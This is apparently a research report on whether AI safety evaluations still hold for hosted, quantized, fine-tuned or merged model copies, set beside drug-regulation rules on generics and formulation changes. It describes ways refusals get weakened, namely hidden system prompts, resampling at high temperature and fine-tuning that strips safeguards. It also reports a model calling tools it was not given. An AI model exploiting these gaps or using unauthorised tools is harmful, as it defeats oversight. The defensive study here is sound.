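The main fault was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. A second fault put stray code into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty. After the Kimi team corrected the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000 with the same weights. The author didn't measure refusals, but a model that doesn't get the cue to answer as an assistant may also refuse less reliably.

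A remaining problem, more directly related to safety, was that the model sometimes called tools that weren't included in the current request, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the model to the tools in the request. Like other outer safeguards, the Enforcer isn't part of the download, so a company that tested Kimi through Moonshot's service and then ran the weights itself would lose it, perhaps without knowing.

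Outside testers can find it hard to tell whether a refusal comes from a model's weights or from a filter around them. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biological research prompts. Nearly all the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, a pattern the paper attributes more to how users access the model than to the weights. Refusal rates measured through a developer's service may therefore be higher than those of the weights alone. For an open-weight model, the developer's report could then overstate how often a downloaded copy refuses.

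A host can also add standing instructions, known as a system prompt, that customers may never see. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) lists hidden system prompts that defeat refusal as a risk of services that resell access to models. A system prompt could also weaken refusals unintentionally. If the homework app tells the model to always give the student a full answer, the model might comply with some borderline requests it would otherwise refuse.

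*The Instability of Safety* (2025) supports Prasad and Pal's finding that refusals can become less consistent at higher temperatures. Refusal decisions flipped between runs at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. For 69% of the prompts that drew a harmful answer at least once, an attacker could expect to get one within five tries. Lower temperatures aren't always available. Moonshot's service enforces temperature 1 when Kimi reasons before answering, because many of the odd benchmark results users reported came from wrong settings, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. A safety evaluation of that mode at temperature 0 would test a setting that the service's users never get.

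Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that hosts of the same named models also differ in context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once), speed and error handling. Several of them work for the service that collected the data, and they didn't test safety. But a host with a shorter context limit may have to drop part of a long conversation. If its software drops the beginning, the safety instructions could be lost.

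### One model name, 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, researchers checked whether companies that sold access to Llama models were really serving the weights that Meta had released. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from each host and from Meta's weights. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same character, then calculated:

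*D* = average similarity within Meta's answers + average similarity within the host's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, so *D* should be close to zero. If the averages were 30 and 34 matching characters within the sets and 29 between them, *D* would be 30 + 34 − 2 × 29 = 6. To see how large *D* could be by chance, the researchers simulated the test with both sets coming from Meta's weights.

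Of 31 endpoints tested across nine companies (an endpoint is a given model at a given host), 11 differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Only two companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper declares this conflict of interest.

The test can't show why an endpoint differs or whether it is less safe. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the original's, but this could just as easily come from its sampling settings as from altered weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) argues more broadly that comparing a host with a single reference set-up confuses ordinary configuration choices with model substitution. Hosts choose the temperature, repetition penalties, default system prompt and software, usually without documenting them.

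Newer audits are designed to ignore a host's choice of temperature and system prompt and to catch only hosts that secretly serve a cheaper model. That makes sense for detecting fraud, but a host could pass one of these audits while using a temperature or system prompt that makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Audits may also detect differences in precision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares hosts that declare different precisions for the same model. The test distinguished 16-bit from 8-bit Qwen3 235B perfectly from the text alone, but it scored only 0.67 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on 8-bit versus 4-bit DeepSeek-V3.2. Each precision came from a different host, so something other than precision may explain the differences.

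Moonshot, which developed the parent Kimi models, checks whether other hosts' versions match its own. An earlier tool, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, replays official prompts at another host and compares the tool calls with Moonshot's. When Moonshot examined more hosts, it found that gaps between third-party services and its own were widespread. Its new verifier checks whether a host enforces the right settings, then tests the model on images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. The full process takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

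None of the checks measures refusal. But the method would work well for a safety check, because the developer publishes reference results and every host runs the same tests. A few hundred harmful requests would add little time to a 15-hour run.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Training a model for one task can change how it handles others. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 coding examples, with a setting that kept each change to the weights small. After 42 updates, their test could tell the new model from the original more than half the time by comparing how they continued Wikipedia passages. The change wasn't necessarily harmful, but a developer can't assume that training on coding data won't affect a model's refusals.

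Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers, both models complied with more harmful requests. As with distillation, a possible reason is that the training data lacked examples of refusals.

QLoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, trains an adapter on top of a compressed (4-bit) model, which makes fine-tuning possible on cheaper hardware. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) cites evidence that this can substantially weaken safety training, and proposes a repair that moves the altered weights back towards patterns associated with safe behaviour. Because QLoRA involves both compression and fine-tuning, testing the compression and the training data separately wouldn't cover the resulting model.

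Refusal can also survive extensive retraining. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour varies less within model families than between them. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% on one set of prompts, and unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. But Meta gave each generation its own safety training. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on homework answers usually won't add safety training, so stability across Meta's releases is weak evidence about how the company's version will behave.

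Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can predict the largest change in behaviour from a given amount of fine-tuning, and they doubt that one will appear soon. Without one, a developer can't set a safe limit, such as a number of training steps below which no new tests are needed. For now, the developer has to train the model first and test it afterwards.

Some people also fine-tune models specifically to remove their safeguards, and the parent's refusal results are no guide to how those derivatives behave.

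### What survives a merge?

Merging can dilute safety training without any further training. Suppose safety training raised one weight from 0.30 to 0.40, and that weight is still 0.30 in a coding model made from the same base without safety training. Averaging the two models gives 0.35, which keeps half the change. Refusal depends on many weights acting together, so keeping half the change could preserve most refusals or very few.

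In 2024, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that merging models can pass on the unsafe behaviour of one model along with the skills of the others. Even if every original model has passed its own safety tests, those results don't show that the merged model is safe, because the combination hasn't been tested.

### Which file did the developer test?

A company that wants to rely on an evaluation first needs to know whether its file is the one that was tested and, if not, how it differs. The name is a rough guide at best. Ferrara measured the actual precision of several files by dividing the total size of their weights by the number of weights.

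| Model | Label | Measured bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 4-bit | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4-bit | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2-bit | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2-bit | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 1-bit | 1.1 |

These figures show that the labels overstate compression by 11% to 40%, because the files use more bits per weight than their names suggest. But Ferrara claimed in an essay for Tech Policy Press that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. That factor appears to be the total reduction from 16 bits, since 16 ÷ 5.2 is about 3 and 16 ÷ 1.1 is about 14.

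The labels are inaccurate because the people who make the files keep sensitive parts at higher precision. In the 2-bit Qwen file, for example, some parts use about 2.1 bits per weight and the output layer about 4.5. The mistake doesn't undermine Ferrara's advice that evaluators should record the precision of the file they test, since the two files labelled 2-bit differ by about a quarter in measured precision.

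A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different code. If a developer publishes the hash of the file it tested, anyone can check whether a download is identical. A digital signature also shows who published the file. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and users check the signature with a matching public key. Neither method shows that the file is safe, and neither helps customers of a hosted service, who never receive the file.

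The volunteer's 4-bit file will always have a different hash from its 16-bit parent. Connecting the two requires a lineage record, which might list the parent's hash, the conversion program and the settings. If the conversion gives the same result every time, someone else can repeat it and compare the hashes. Fine-tuning is harder to reproduce exactly, so users may have to trust the record.

In *Change-Provenant Supervision*, Salas (2026) argues that users can't work out a model's ancestry from its answers. Salas compared two adapters for Qwen3 14B, one trained on decisions made under an old policy and the other on decisions made under its replacement. The training data conflicted in 32 cases, but when the test prompts left out the policy, both adapters produced identical plans for all 80 inputs.

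One example is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. The result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' test, because a limited test can reveal that two models differ but can't establish that they have the same history when their answers match. That history can matter for safety if training has left a tendency that the test prompts don't bring out.

A lineage record alone cannot prove that it is complete. In a simulation, Salas traced six policy changes through complete records and found all 40 training examples that had become invalid. With one important link missing for each policy change, the same search found 34. A separate check of every example rejected all six packages that still contained invalid ones. Salas recommends using the record to decide where to look first and the separate check to decide whether to accept the model. For a compressed or fine-tuned model,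 the equivalent would be to choose tests based on its history, then use the results to decide whether to accept it.

Chae and colleagues propose a model card template, called a Safety Card, that would make this history public. The card would list the exact base model, any merging method and any other models whose outputs went into the training data. It would also report how the model handles direct harmful requests, rephrased requests, role play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks, and who or what judged the answers. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace the card. After fine-tuning, they should at least spot-check the main safety scenarios and mark which parts of the old card still apply.

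Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by the sites that host models. They leave cryptographic signing and automatic tracking of a model's history to future work. The card's identity section covers the model's name and version, type, access to tools, number of weights and training compute, but not its numerical precision, file hash or prompt template. The company behind the homework app could not tell from a completed identity section whether the developer had tested the 16-bit file or a 4-bit one.

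## How do drug regulators decide that a generic can rely on the original's trials?

A generic drug can rely on the original's trials if it has the same active ingredient, strength and form, and its maker shows that the two products are bioequivalent. The maker usually does this by giving both to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measuring how much of the drug reaches their blood, and how fast. The maker doesn't have to repeat the trials that showed the original to be safe and effective, which often involve thousands of patients.

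Much like the company behind the homework app, the maker of a generic has a product that nobody has put through the original tests. But drug regulators have decided in advance what the maker must measure and how close the result must be to the original drug's.

In the United States, a generic's maker files an abbreviated new drug application (ANDA) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application identifies the approved drug whose trials it relies on, known as the reference product. The FDA updated its advice on these applications in May 2026. *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) covers how to run bioequivalence studies, and *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) covers how to analyse them. Neither is legally binding, so a maker can propose another method.

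### Why a blood test can replace a clinical trial

Two companies' tablets can contain the same drug but different binders and coatings, so they may dissolve at different speeds. Once the drug is in the blood, it no longer matters which tablet it came from. If both tablets produce the same concentration over time, they should lower blood pressure by the same amount and cause headaches equally often. Measuring blood concentration therefore substitutes for measuring many outcomes directly, including side effects too rare to show up in a small study.

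US regulations list the accepted methods in descending order of accuracy, sensitivity and reproducibility, and blood measurements rank above trials in patients. Although patients' health is what matters, it depends on many things besides the tablet, so trials are less sensitive to differences between tablets. A generic that delivered 15% less of a blood-pressure drug might perform almost as well as the original in a trial, while blood tests could reveal the shortfall.

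The method doesn't suit drugs that act before they reach the blood, such as antacids and creams that treat the skin. For some of these, the FDA recommends a trial that compares the generic, the original and a placebo in patients. Both drugs must work better than the placebo, because two products that did nothing would also give equal results.

### Inside a standard study

Most studies use a crossover design, in which each volunteer takes both products in random order. Researchers wait more than five half-lives between the two doses. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the drug, so only about 3% of the first dose remains after five.

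The volunteers are usually healthy, even though the drug is for people who are ill. The FDA's *M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), its version of an international guideline, explains that using healthy volunteers reduces variation unrelated to the products. A single dose also reveals differences better than repeated doses do. The study is therefore a sensitive comparison of two tablets and is not meant to imitate ordinary treatment.

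For most ordinary tablets, volunteers fast overnight and then swallow the highest strength with a glass of water. If food might affect the generic and the original differently, the maker repeats the study after a high-fat breakfast of 900 to 1,000 calories.

Staff usually take 12 to 18 blood samples around each dose and plot the drug's concentration against time. Two numbers summarize the curve:

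- **AUC**, the area under the curve, measures total exposure. If samples taken an hour apart contain 8 and 6 nanograms per millilitre, that hour adds about 7 to the area.
- **Cmax**, the highest measured concentration, reflects how fast the body absorbs the drug. Too high a peak can cause side effects, and too low a peak may never reach an effective level.

Two drugs can match on both numbers and still have differently shaped curves. In 2014, the FDA stopped rating two generics of Concerta, a long-acting drug for attention deficit disorder, as interchangeable with the original. It had approved both as bioequivalent, but later found that they might deliver the drug more slowly 7 to 12 hours after a dose. When timing matters, the FDA can also ask for a partial AUC, which measures exposure over a chosen period.

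### Ratios and logarithms

The crossover design removes most of the differences between people. In the 2022 draft of its statistical advice, the FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), the agency starts from this equation:

AUC = *F* × *D* / *CL*

*F* is the fraction of the drug absorbed, *D* is the dose, and *CL* is clearance, or how quickly the person's body removes the drug. Each volunteer takes the same dose of both products and should clear them at about the same rate, so dividing one AUC by the other cancels *D* and *CL* and leaves the ratio of the fractions absorbed.

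Suppose a volunteer who clears the drug quickly has an AUC of 38 on the generic and 40 on the original, and one who clears it slowly has AUCs of 114 and 120. The differences are 2 and 6, but both ratios are 0.95.

Ordinary averages don't work well for ratios. If one volunteer's ratio is 0.80 and another's is 1.25, the average is 1.025, which suggests that the generic delivers slightly more than the original. But 0.80 is 4/5 and 1.25 is 5/4, so the two differences should cancel out. Analysts therefore average the logarithms of the ratios and convert back, which gives the ratio of the geometric means, in this case exactly 1.

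This is also why the limits for a generic are 80% and 125% rather than 80% and 120%. The natural logarithms of 0.80 and 1.25 are −0.223 and +0.223, equally far from zero, so swapping the generic and the original would not change the result.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

US law calls a generic bioequivalent if its rate and extent of absorption "do not show a significant difference" from the original's. An ordinary statistical test would be a poor way to check this, because it starts by assuming that the products are the same and looks for strong evidence that they differ. A small, careless study would rarely find such evidence, so a maker would be more likely to succeed with a worse study.

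Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption, as *Equivalence Testing Under Privacy Constraints* (Pareek, Molinari and colleagues, 2026) explains. The analyst assumes that the products are not equivalent, and the maker has to supply enough evidence to reject that assumption, so poor data count against the maker.

The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure. One test's hypothesis is that the true ratio is 0.80 or lower, and the other's is that it is 1.25 or higher. The generic passes only if the data reject both hypotheses, each at the 5% level. The true ratio can't be both too low and too high, so the chance of passing a generic that is truly outside the limits is at most 5%.

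The usual way to run both tests at once is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the ratio, which leaves 5% on each side, and check that the whole interval lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Both AUC and Cmax must pass this check.

Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, argued for using two one-sided tests in 1987. At the time, analysts often ran an ordinary test for a difference, then checked that the study would probably have detected a large one. Schuirmann compared the methods and found that the two one-sided tests performed better in most cases. The FDA has recommended them since 1992.

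### One generic passes and another fails

Take two generics of a drug whose absorption varies moderately from one dose to the next. On the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation within a person, *s*, is 0.22. For a simple crossover study with *n* volunteers, the 90% interval for the logarithm of the ratio *R* is:

ln *R* ± *t* × *s* × √(2/*n*)

The multiplier *t* comes from a standard statistical table and is larger for small studies.

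Generic A's maker tests 44 volunteers and finds a ratio of 0.95. The logarithm of 0.95 is −0.051, and the second part of the formula is 1.68 × 0.22 × √(2/44) = 0.079. The interval therefore runs from −0.130 to 0.028, which converts back to ratios of 0.88 and 1.03.

Generic B's maker tests 12 volunteers, the minimum the FDA accepts, and finds a ratio of 0.93. Its logarithm is −0.073, and the second part is 1.81 × 0.22 × √(2/12) = 0.163. Converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from 0.79 to 1.09.

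| | Generic A | Generic B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ratio | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 90% confidence interval | 0.88 to 1.03 | 0.79 to 1.09 |
| Is the true ratio above 0.80? | Shown | Not shown |
| Is the true ratio below 1.25? | Shown | Shown |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Both intervals include 1, so an ordinary test would find no significant difference in either study. Generic B fails because its data are also compatible with a true ratio of 0.79. That doesn't show it is a worse product. If the maker had tested 24 volunteers and found the same ratio and variation, the interval would have been 0.83 to 1.04, and the generic would have passed.

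A generic can also pass despite good evidence that it delivers slightly less than the original. For example, a large study might give an interval of 0.92 to 0.98, and the generic would pass because the difference is well within the limits.

Generic B's maker can't keep adding volunteers until the interval fits. The FDA's draft guidance allows adding people after the analysis only if the maker planned for this from the start and controlled the extra risk of error. The maker also can't discard a volunteer's results just because they look odd, and must submit every study of the same formulation, including those that failed.

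Flexible analysis can weaken the 5% guarantee even when each test is valid. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) give an example in which trying a second valid bioequivalence test whenever the first failed raised the rate of wrongly passing a generic to 5.87%. They also had an AI model repeatedly revise an automated analyst of bioequivalence studies. Without a check on the revisions, the error rate reached 9.8%.

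### Do generics differ from originals by up to 20%?

The 80% and 125% limits apply to how much drug reaches the blood. People often mistakenly take the 80% limit to mean that a generic can contain 20% less drug. A generic has the same labelled strength as the original, and the FDA recommends that the measured drug content of the two batches in the study differ by no more than 5%.

A generic also can't easily pass if the average amount in the blood is 20% lower, because the whole confidence interval has to fit within the limits. In a study of 24 volunteers with the variation in the example, the measured ratio would have to be between about 0.89 and 1.12. A generic with a true ratio of exactly 0.80 would pass at most one time in 20.

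Approved generics are usually much closer to the original than the limits require. In 2009, Barbara Davit and colleagues at the FDA reviewed 2,070 studies of generics that the agency had approved between 1996 and 2007. On average, the generic and the original differed by 3.6% in AUC and 4.4% in Cmax. In nearly 98% of the studies, the difference in AUC was below 10%.

The review covered only approved products, so it leaves out generics that companies tried to make but never got approved. It compared each generic with the original, not with other generics. If one generic puts 0.95 times as much drug in the blood as the original and another puts 1.05 times as much, a patient who switches from the first to the second gets about 11% more, though no study may have compared the two.

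A generic can match the original on average even if a few patients absorb it unusually well and others unusually badly, much as a compressed model can keep the same score while its answers to individual questions change. In 2001, the FDA introduced a method called individual bioequivalence, which also compared how much responses varied, but regulators no longer use it. Most generics need only match on average, so patients depend on large individual differences being rare.

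### Who chose 20%?

Regulators chose the 20% margin because they judged that, for most drugs, a change in exposure of less than 20% wouldn't make a noticeable difference to patients. The FDA describes the limits as based on "a clinical judgment" that products outside them should stay off the market.

Accounts differ on where the number came from. In a 2004 discussion on PharmPK, an email list for specialists in how the body handles drugs, Peter Gingras of the generic maker Apotex linked it to manufacturing standards. These typically allowed a single tablet to contain 75% to 125% of the labelled amount, so a much stricter limit on absorption would have made little sense. Another contributor wrote that companies were using limits of around 20% long before regulators wrote any down. In *Where did the 80-125% bioequivalence criteria come from*, the software company Certara calls the basis for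 the range "arbitrary … sort of".

A margin of 20% in either direction originally meant 80% to 120%. In 1991, an FDA advisory committee recommended using a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios rather than differences. On that scale, the upper limit corresponding to 80% is 125%, because 1/0.8 = 1.25.

A margin chosen by judgement can still be useful. Everyone knows it before the study starts, so a maker can't pick one to suit the results. It is also loosely linked to patients' health, because doctors know roughly how a drug's effects change with its concentration from the original's trials, in which researchers usually test several doses. Without that knowledge, regulators could measure a 10% difference precisely and still not know whether it mattered.

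### Narrower and wider limits

For some drugs, a 20% change in exposure could be dangerous. Too much warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding, and too little can allow a clot to form. Regulators call such drugs narrow therapeutic index drugs because an effective dose is close to a harmful one.

The FDA ties the limits for these drugs to how much the original varies within the same person. Volunteers take each product twice, so that researchers can see how much the original differs from itself. The limits for the logarithm of the ratio are then:

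± *s* × ln(1.11) / 0.10

Here, *s* is the original's standard deviation within a person. The limits are about 90% and 111% when *s* is 0.10, and tighten to about 95% and 105% when it is 0.05. The generic must also pass the ordinary 80% to 125% test, so high variation can't widen the limits beyond that range.

A third test compares how much each product's absorption varies from dose to dose. In the FDA's draft, the analyst estimates the largest plausible ratio of the generic's standard deviation to the original's, and the generic fails if that ratio is 2.5 or more. A generic could therefore match the original's average absorption and still fail because its absorption varied too much.

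Highly variable drugs have the opposite problem, because even a generic identical to the original may fail an ordinary study unless the study is large. A drug is highly variable if its absorption varies by 30% or more within the same person, so two doses of the original may be absorbed quite differently. For an identical generic to have an 80% chance of passing, an ordinary study would need about 20 volunteers if *s* were 0.22 and about 90 if *s* were 0.50. The ordinary rule would therefore expose many more people to the drug just to confirm that two identical products were the same.

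For these drugs, the FDA lets the limits widen with the original's variation. On a log scale, the limits become ± *s* × ln(1.25) / 0.25, where *s* is the original's standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.40 gives limits of about 70% and 143%. The measured ratio must still lie between 80% and 125%, so a maker can't use the wider limits to sell a product that is clearly different on average.

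The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses the same 80% to 125% rule for most drugs but handles the exceptions differently. Its figures in the table come from its 2010 guideline.

| Type of drug | FDA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Most drugs | 80% to 125% | 80% to 125% |
| Narrow therapeutic index | Limits tighten as the original's variation falls; the generic must also pass at 80% to 125% and be similarly consistent | 90% to 111% for AUC, and for Cmax where the peak is especially important |
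| Highly variable | Limits can widen for both AUC and Cmax | Limits can widen only for Cmax, to no more than about 70% to 143% |

The two agencies have aligned much of their other guidance through M13A, a guideline on ordinary tablets and capsules. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The FDA issued it in October 2024, and it took effect in the EU on 25 January 2025, according to the EMA's *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (2024). M13A leaves both groups of exceptions to a later guideline, M13C. Because the agencies' rules for those exceptions differ, a generic of a highly variable drug could pass in the United States and fail in Europe on the same AUC data.

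## When does a changed drug formulation need new tests?

The more likely a change in formulation is to affect patients, the more testing it needs. Manufacturers often change a drug or how it is made after approval, for example by adjusting an ingredient, switching equipment or moving to another factory. For the smallest changes, regulators require little more than routine quality checks and a note in the next annual report. Larger changes need laboratory comparisons, and some of the largest need a new bioequivalence study in people. Regulators decide which types of change are low-risk based on experience with many similar products, and they tighten the rules when a type turns out to be less safe than they thought.

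### Three levels of change

In the United States, drug makers follow FDA guidelines called SUPAC (scale-up and postapproval changes). *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes* (1995) covers ordinary tablets and capsules, and sorts changes into three levels. A Level 1 change is unlikely to have any detectable effect on the product, a Level 2 change could have a significant effect, and a Level 3 change is likely to have one.

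A 400-milligram tablet might contain 4 milligrams of magnesium stearate, a lubricant that stops the powder sticking to the machinery. The lubricant repels water, so too much can slow the drug's release. Under the guideline, a change of up to 0.25% of the tablet's weight (1 milligram) is Level 1, and a larger change of up to 0.5% (2 milligrams) is Level 2.

| New amount of lubricant | Level | Main evidence | Reporting |
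|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 1 | Routine quality tests; one batch in long-term storage | Annual report |
| 6 mg | 2 | Dissolution tests; one batch also stored for three months in harsh conditions | FDA approves the change first |
| 7 mg | 3 | Dissolution tests; one to three batches stored in harsh conditions; a bioequivalence study in people | FDA approves the change first |

The level depends on the drug as well as the size of the change. A 6-milligram change would already be Level 3 for warfarin or another drug with a narrow therapeutic range, and for drugs that both dissolve poorly and pass poorly through the gut wall. Adding or removing an inactive ingredient is also Level 3, unless the ingredient only affects colour or flavour.

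In a dissolution test, a machine stirs the tablets in warm liquid while staff measure how much of the drug has dissolved at set times. For a drug that dissolves and crosses the gut wall easily, a Level 2 change passes if 85% of the drug dissolves within 15 minutes. Otherwise, the maker compares the old and new tablets using a similarity factor:

*f*₂ = 50 × log₁₀(100 / √(1 + *d*))

Here, *d* is the average squared difference between the percentages of the old and new tablets dissolved at each time. Suppose 50%, 75% and 90% of the drug has dissolved from the old tablet after 15, 30 and 45 minutes, and 44%, 70% and 88% from the new one. The differences are 6, 5 and 2, so *d* is (36 + 25 + 4)/3, or about 21.7, and *f*₂ is 66. Identical results give an *f*₂ of 100, and a constant gap of 10 percentage points gives just under 50. The FDA considers the results similar if *f*₂ is 50 or more.

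A drug maker must measure every change against the composition the FDA approved. If it raises the lubricant from 4 milligrams to 5 one year and from 5 to 6 the next, the second change is Level 2 because the tablet now has 2 milligrams more than the approved recipe. Without this rule, a maker could reach almost any recipe in small steps, much as an AI model can drift from the tested version over many rounds of modification. When a maker files several changes together, the strictest reporting category applies to all of them, according to Niles (2025), a presentation at a conference on generic drugs.

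Even a Level 3 change doesn't always require a human study. Moving production to a distant factory is Level 3, but if the equipment, procedures and working conditions stay the same, the maker needs only dissolution and stability tests. Switching from wet granulation, which binds the powder with liquid, to direct compression of dry powder is also Level 3, but does require a human study. The FDA reserves human studies for large changes to the recipe or the type of process.

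The limits came partly from an industry workshop, manufacturing research that the FDA commissioned at the University of Maryland, and work at the universities of Michigan and Uppsala on how drugs cross the gut wall. The limits are more than 30 years old. In March 2026, the FDA (2026) invited comments on the whole SUPAC series.

### Variations in the European Union

The EU calls such changes "variations." MedPath's *European Commission Publishes New Variations Guidelines to Streamline Drug Lifecycle Management* describes three types. Type IA changes are minor and have minimal impact, so a company can make them first and report them later. Type IB changes are also minor, but the company must notify the regulator and wait 30 days for objections. Type II changes are major, such as a new use for the drug, and need approval in advance. A change that fits none of the listed categories normally counts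 as Type IB rather than Type IA.

According to the EMA's *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*, an amended regulation has applied since 1 January 2025 and new guidelines since 15 January 2026. The consultancy Freyr reports in *EMA New EC Variations Guidelines Now in Full Effect* that the guidelines replaced a 2013 version and reclassified many changes.

### When a laboratory test can replace a human study

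A biowaiver is permission to skip a human bioequivalence study because other evidence makes it unnecessary. Two guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) cover the most common cases.

The first, M9, depends on the drug's properties. The council adopted it on 20 November 2019, according to the ECA Academy's *ICH M9 BCS-based biowaivers and Q&A´s adopted*. If the highest dose dissolves in a glass of water (250 millilitres) at any acidity between the stomach's and the small intestine's, and the gut absorbs nearly all of it, a tablet that releases the drug quickly behaves much like a drink of the dissolved drug. Showing that the tablet dissolves quickly can then replace the human study.

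M9 is stricter if the drug dissolves easily but crosses the gut wall poorly. Both products must release at least 85% of the drug within 15 minutes, and their inactive ingredients must closely match, because some of these change how much of the drug the gut absorbs. Drugs with a narrow therapeutic index don't qualify.

The other guideline, M13B, covers products sold in several strengths. The council adopted the final text, *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (ICH, 2026), on 4 August 2026, and national regulators must now implement it. Suppose a maker has shown bioequivalence for a 10-milligram tablet. The maker can skip the human study for a 5-milligram version if that version contains the same ingredients in the same proportions, is made by the same kind of process and dissolves similarly. To compare dissolution, the maker tests at least 12 tablets of each strength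 in liquids at three levels of acidity and by its usual quality-control method.

If the proportions differ, M13B sets limits on each ingredient that match the 1995 SUPAC limits, and it also limits the total weight. In one of the guideline's examples, the core of the 5-milligram tablet should weigh 75 milligrams but weighs 88.7, mainly because of extra filler. Each ingredient's share is within its limit, but the core is 18.3% heavier than expected, and the limit for this poorly soluble drug is 10%. The maker therefore needs a human study or other evidence that the regulator accepts.

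When a drug's formulation varies too much between strengths for one study to cover them all, the manufacturer may be able to test only the highest and lowest strengths. The strengths in between can rely on those two studies if their dissolution also falls between that of the two tested strengths or matches one of them.

### Budeprion XL: data from 150 mg, approval at 300 mg

M13B doesn't cover extended-release tablets, which release a drug over many hours. An earlier waiver for one such drug shows how extrapolating from one strength to another can fail.

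Wellbutrin XL is an extended-release form of the antidepressant bupropion. In December 2006, the FDA approved a generic version called Budeprion XL, which Impax Laboratories made and Teva sold. Nobody had tested the 300-milligram tablet in a bioequivalence study. High doses of bupropion can cause seizures, and the FDA wanted to avoid exposing healthy volunteers to that risk. The FDA's *Draft Guidance on Bupropion Hydrochloride* let makers skip the 300-milligram study if the 150-milligram tablet had passed its studies, the strengths contained their ingredients in similar proportions, and all strengths had acceptable dissolution results.

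The 150-milligram tablet did pass, as the FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence* (2008) reports. Each figure below compares the generic with Wellbutrin XL.

| Measure | Average ratio | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposure (AUC), fasting | 98% | 91.9% to 104.4% |
| Peak (Cmax), fasting | 89% | 80.3% to 98.2% |
| Total exposure (AUC), after food | 108% | 101.4% to 115.4% |
| Peak (Cmax), after food | 110% | 103.2% to 118.0% |

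The fasting peak only just passed, with a lower bound of 80.3% against a limit of 80%. The generic also peaked after two to three hours, compared with five to six for Wellbutrin XL, but the rules set no limit on timing.

In the first half of 2007, the FDA received 85 reports of problems from patients who had switched to the 300-milligram generic. In 78 of them, the drug had stopped relieving the patient's depression. More than half of the patients who switched back said they improved.

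The FDA responded by estimating how many patients would have gotten worse anyway. In trials of patients who stayed on the same antidepressant, depression returned in about 5% to 8% within a month, so 500 to 800 of every 10,000 people who switched would get worse even if the two tablets were identical. In April 2008, the agency concluded that the products were equivalent and that it would be incorrect to blame the switch. The estimate was a good reason not to treat the reports as proof of a fault, but it couldn't rule one out. The agency still had no human data on the tablet that patients were complaining about.

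The extrapolation was also open to doubt because the two products controlled the drug's release differently. Budeprion XL held the drug in a matrix, while Wellbutrin XL used a membrane. In 2007, the independent laboratory ConsumerLab.com found that Budeprion XL released more of the drug in the first four hours, according to The Medical Letter.

The FDA asked Impax and Teva to test their generic 300-milligram tablet in patients who had reported problems, but the companies ended the study in late 2011 because they couldn't recruit enough of them. The agency had decided in 2010 to sponsor its own study, in 24 healthy adults. The results, described in the FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013), arrived in August 2012 and showed that the generic didn't match Wellbutrin XL in how quickly bupropion reached the blood or in how much of it did.

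On 27 September 2012, the FDA asked Impax to withdraw its extended-release bupropion tablets. The agency formally ended the approval on 18 March 2013, according to its notice *Impax Laboratories, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release Tablets* (2013). *FDA Revokes Approval of 300 mg Generic* (Psychiatric News, 2012) reports that the agency admitted it could have had the data earlier if it had been less cautious about how the tablet was studied.

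Four other companies had received approval for 300-milligram generics in the same way. The FDA suspected that the problem was unique to Budeprion XL, but it asked all four to test their tablets directly. Three passed, and Watson's failed. So two of the five generics approved through this waiver were not equivalent at the higher strength.

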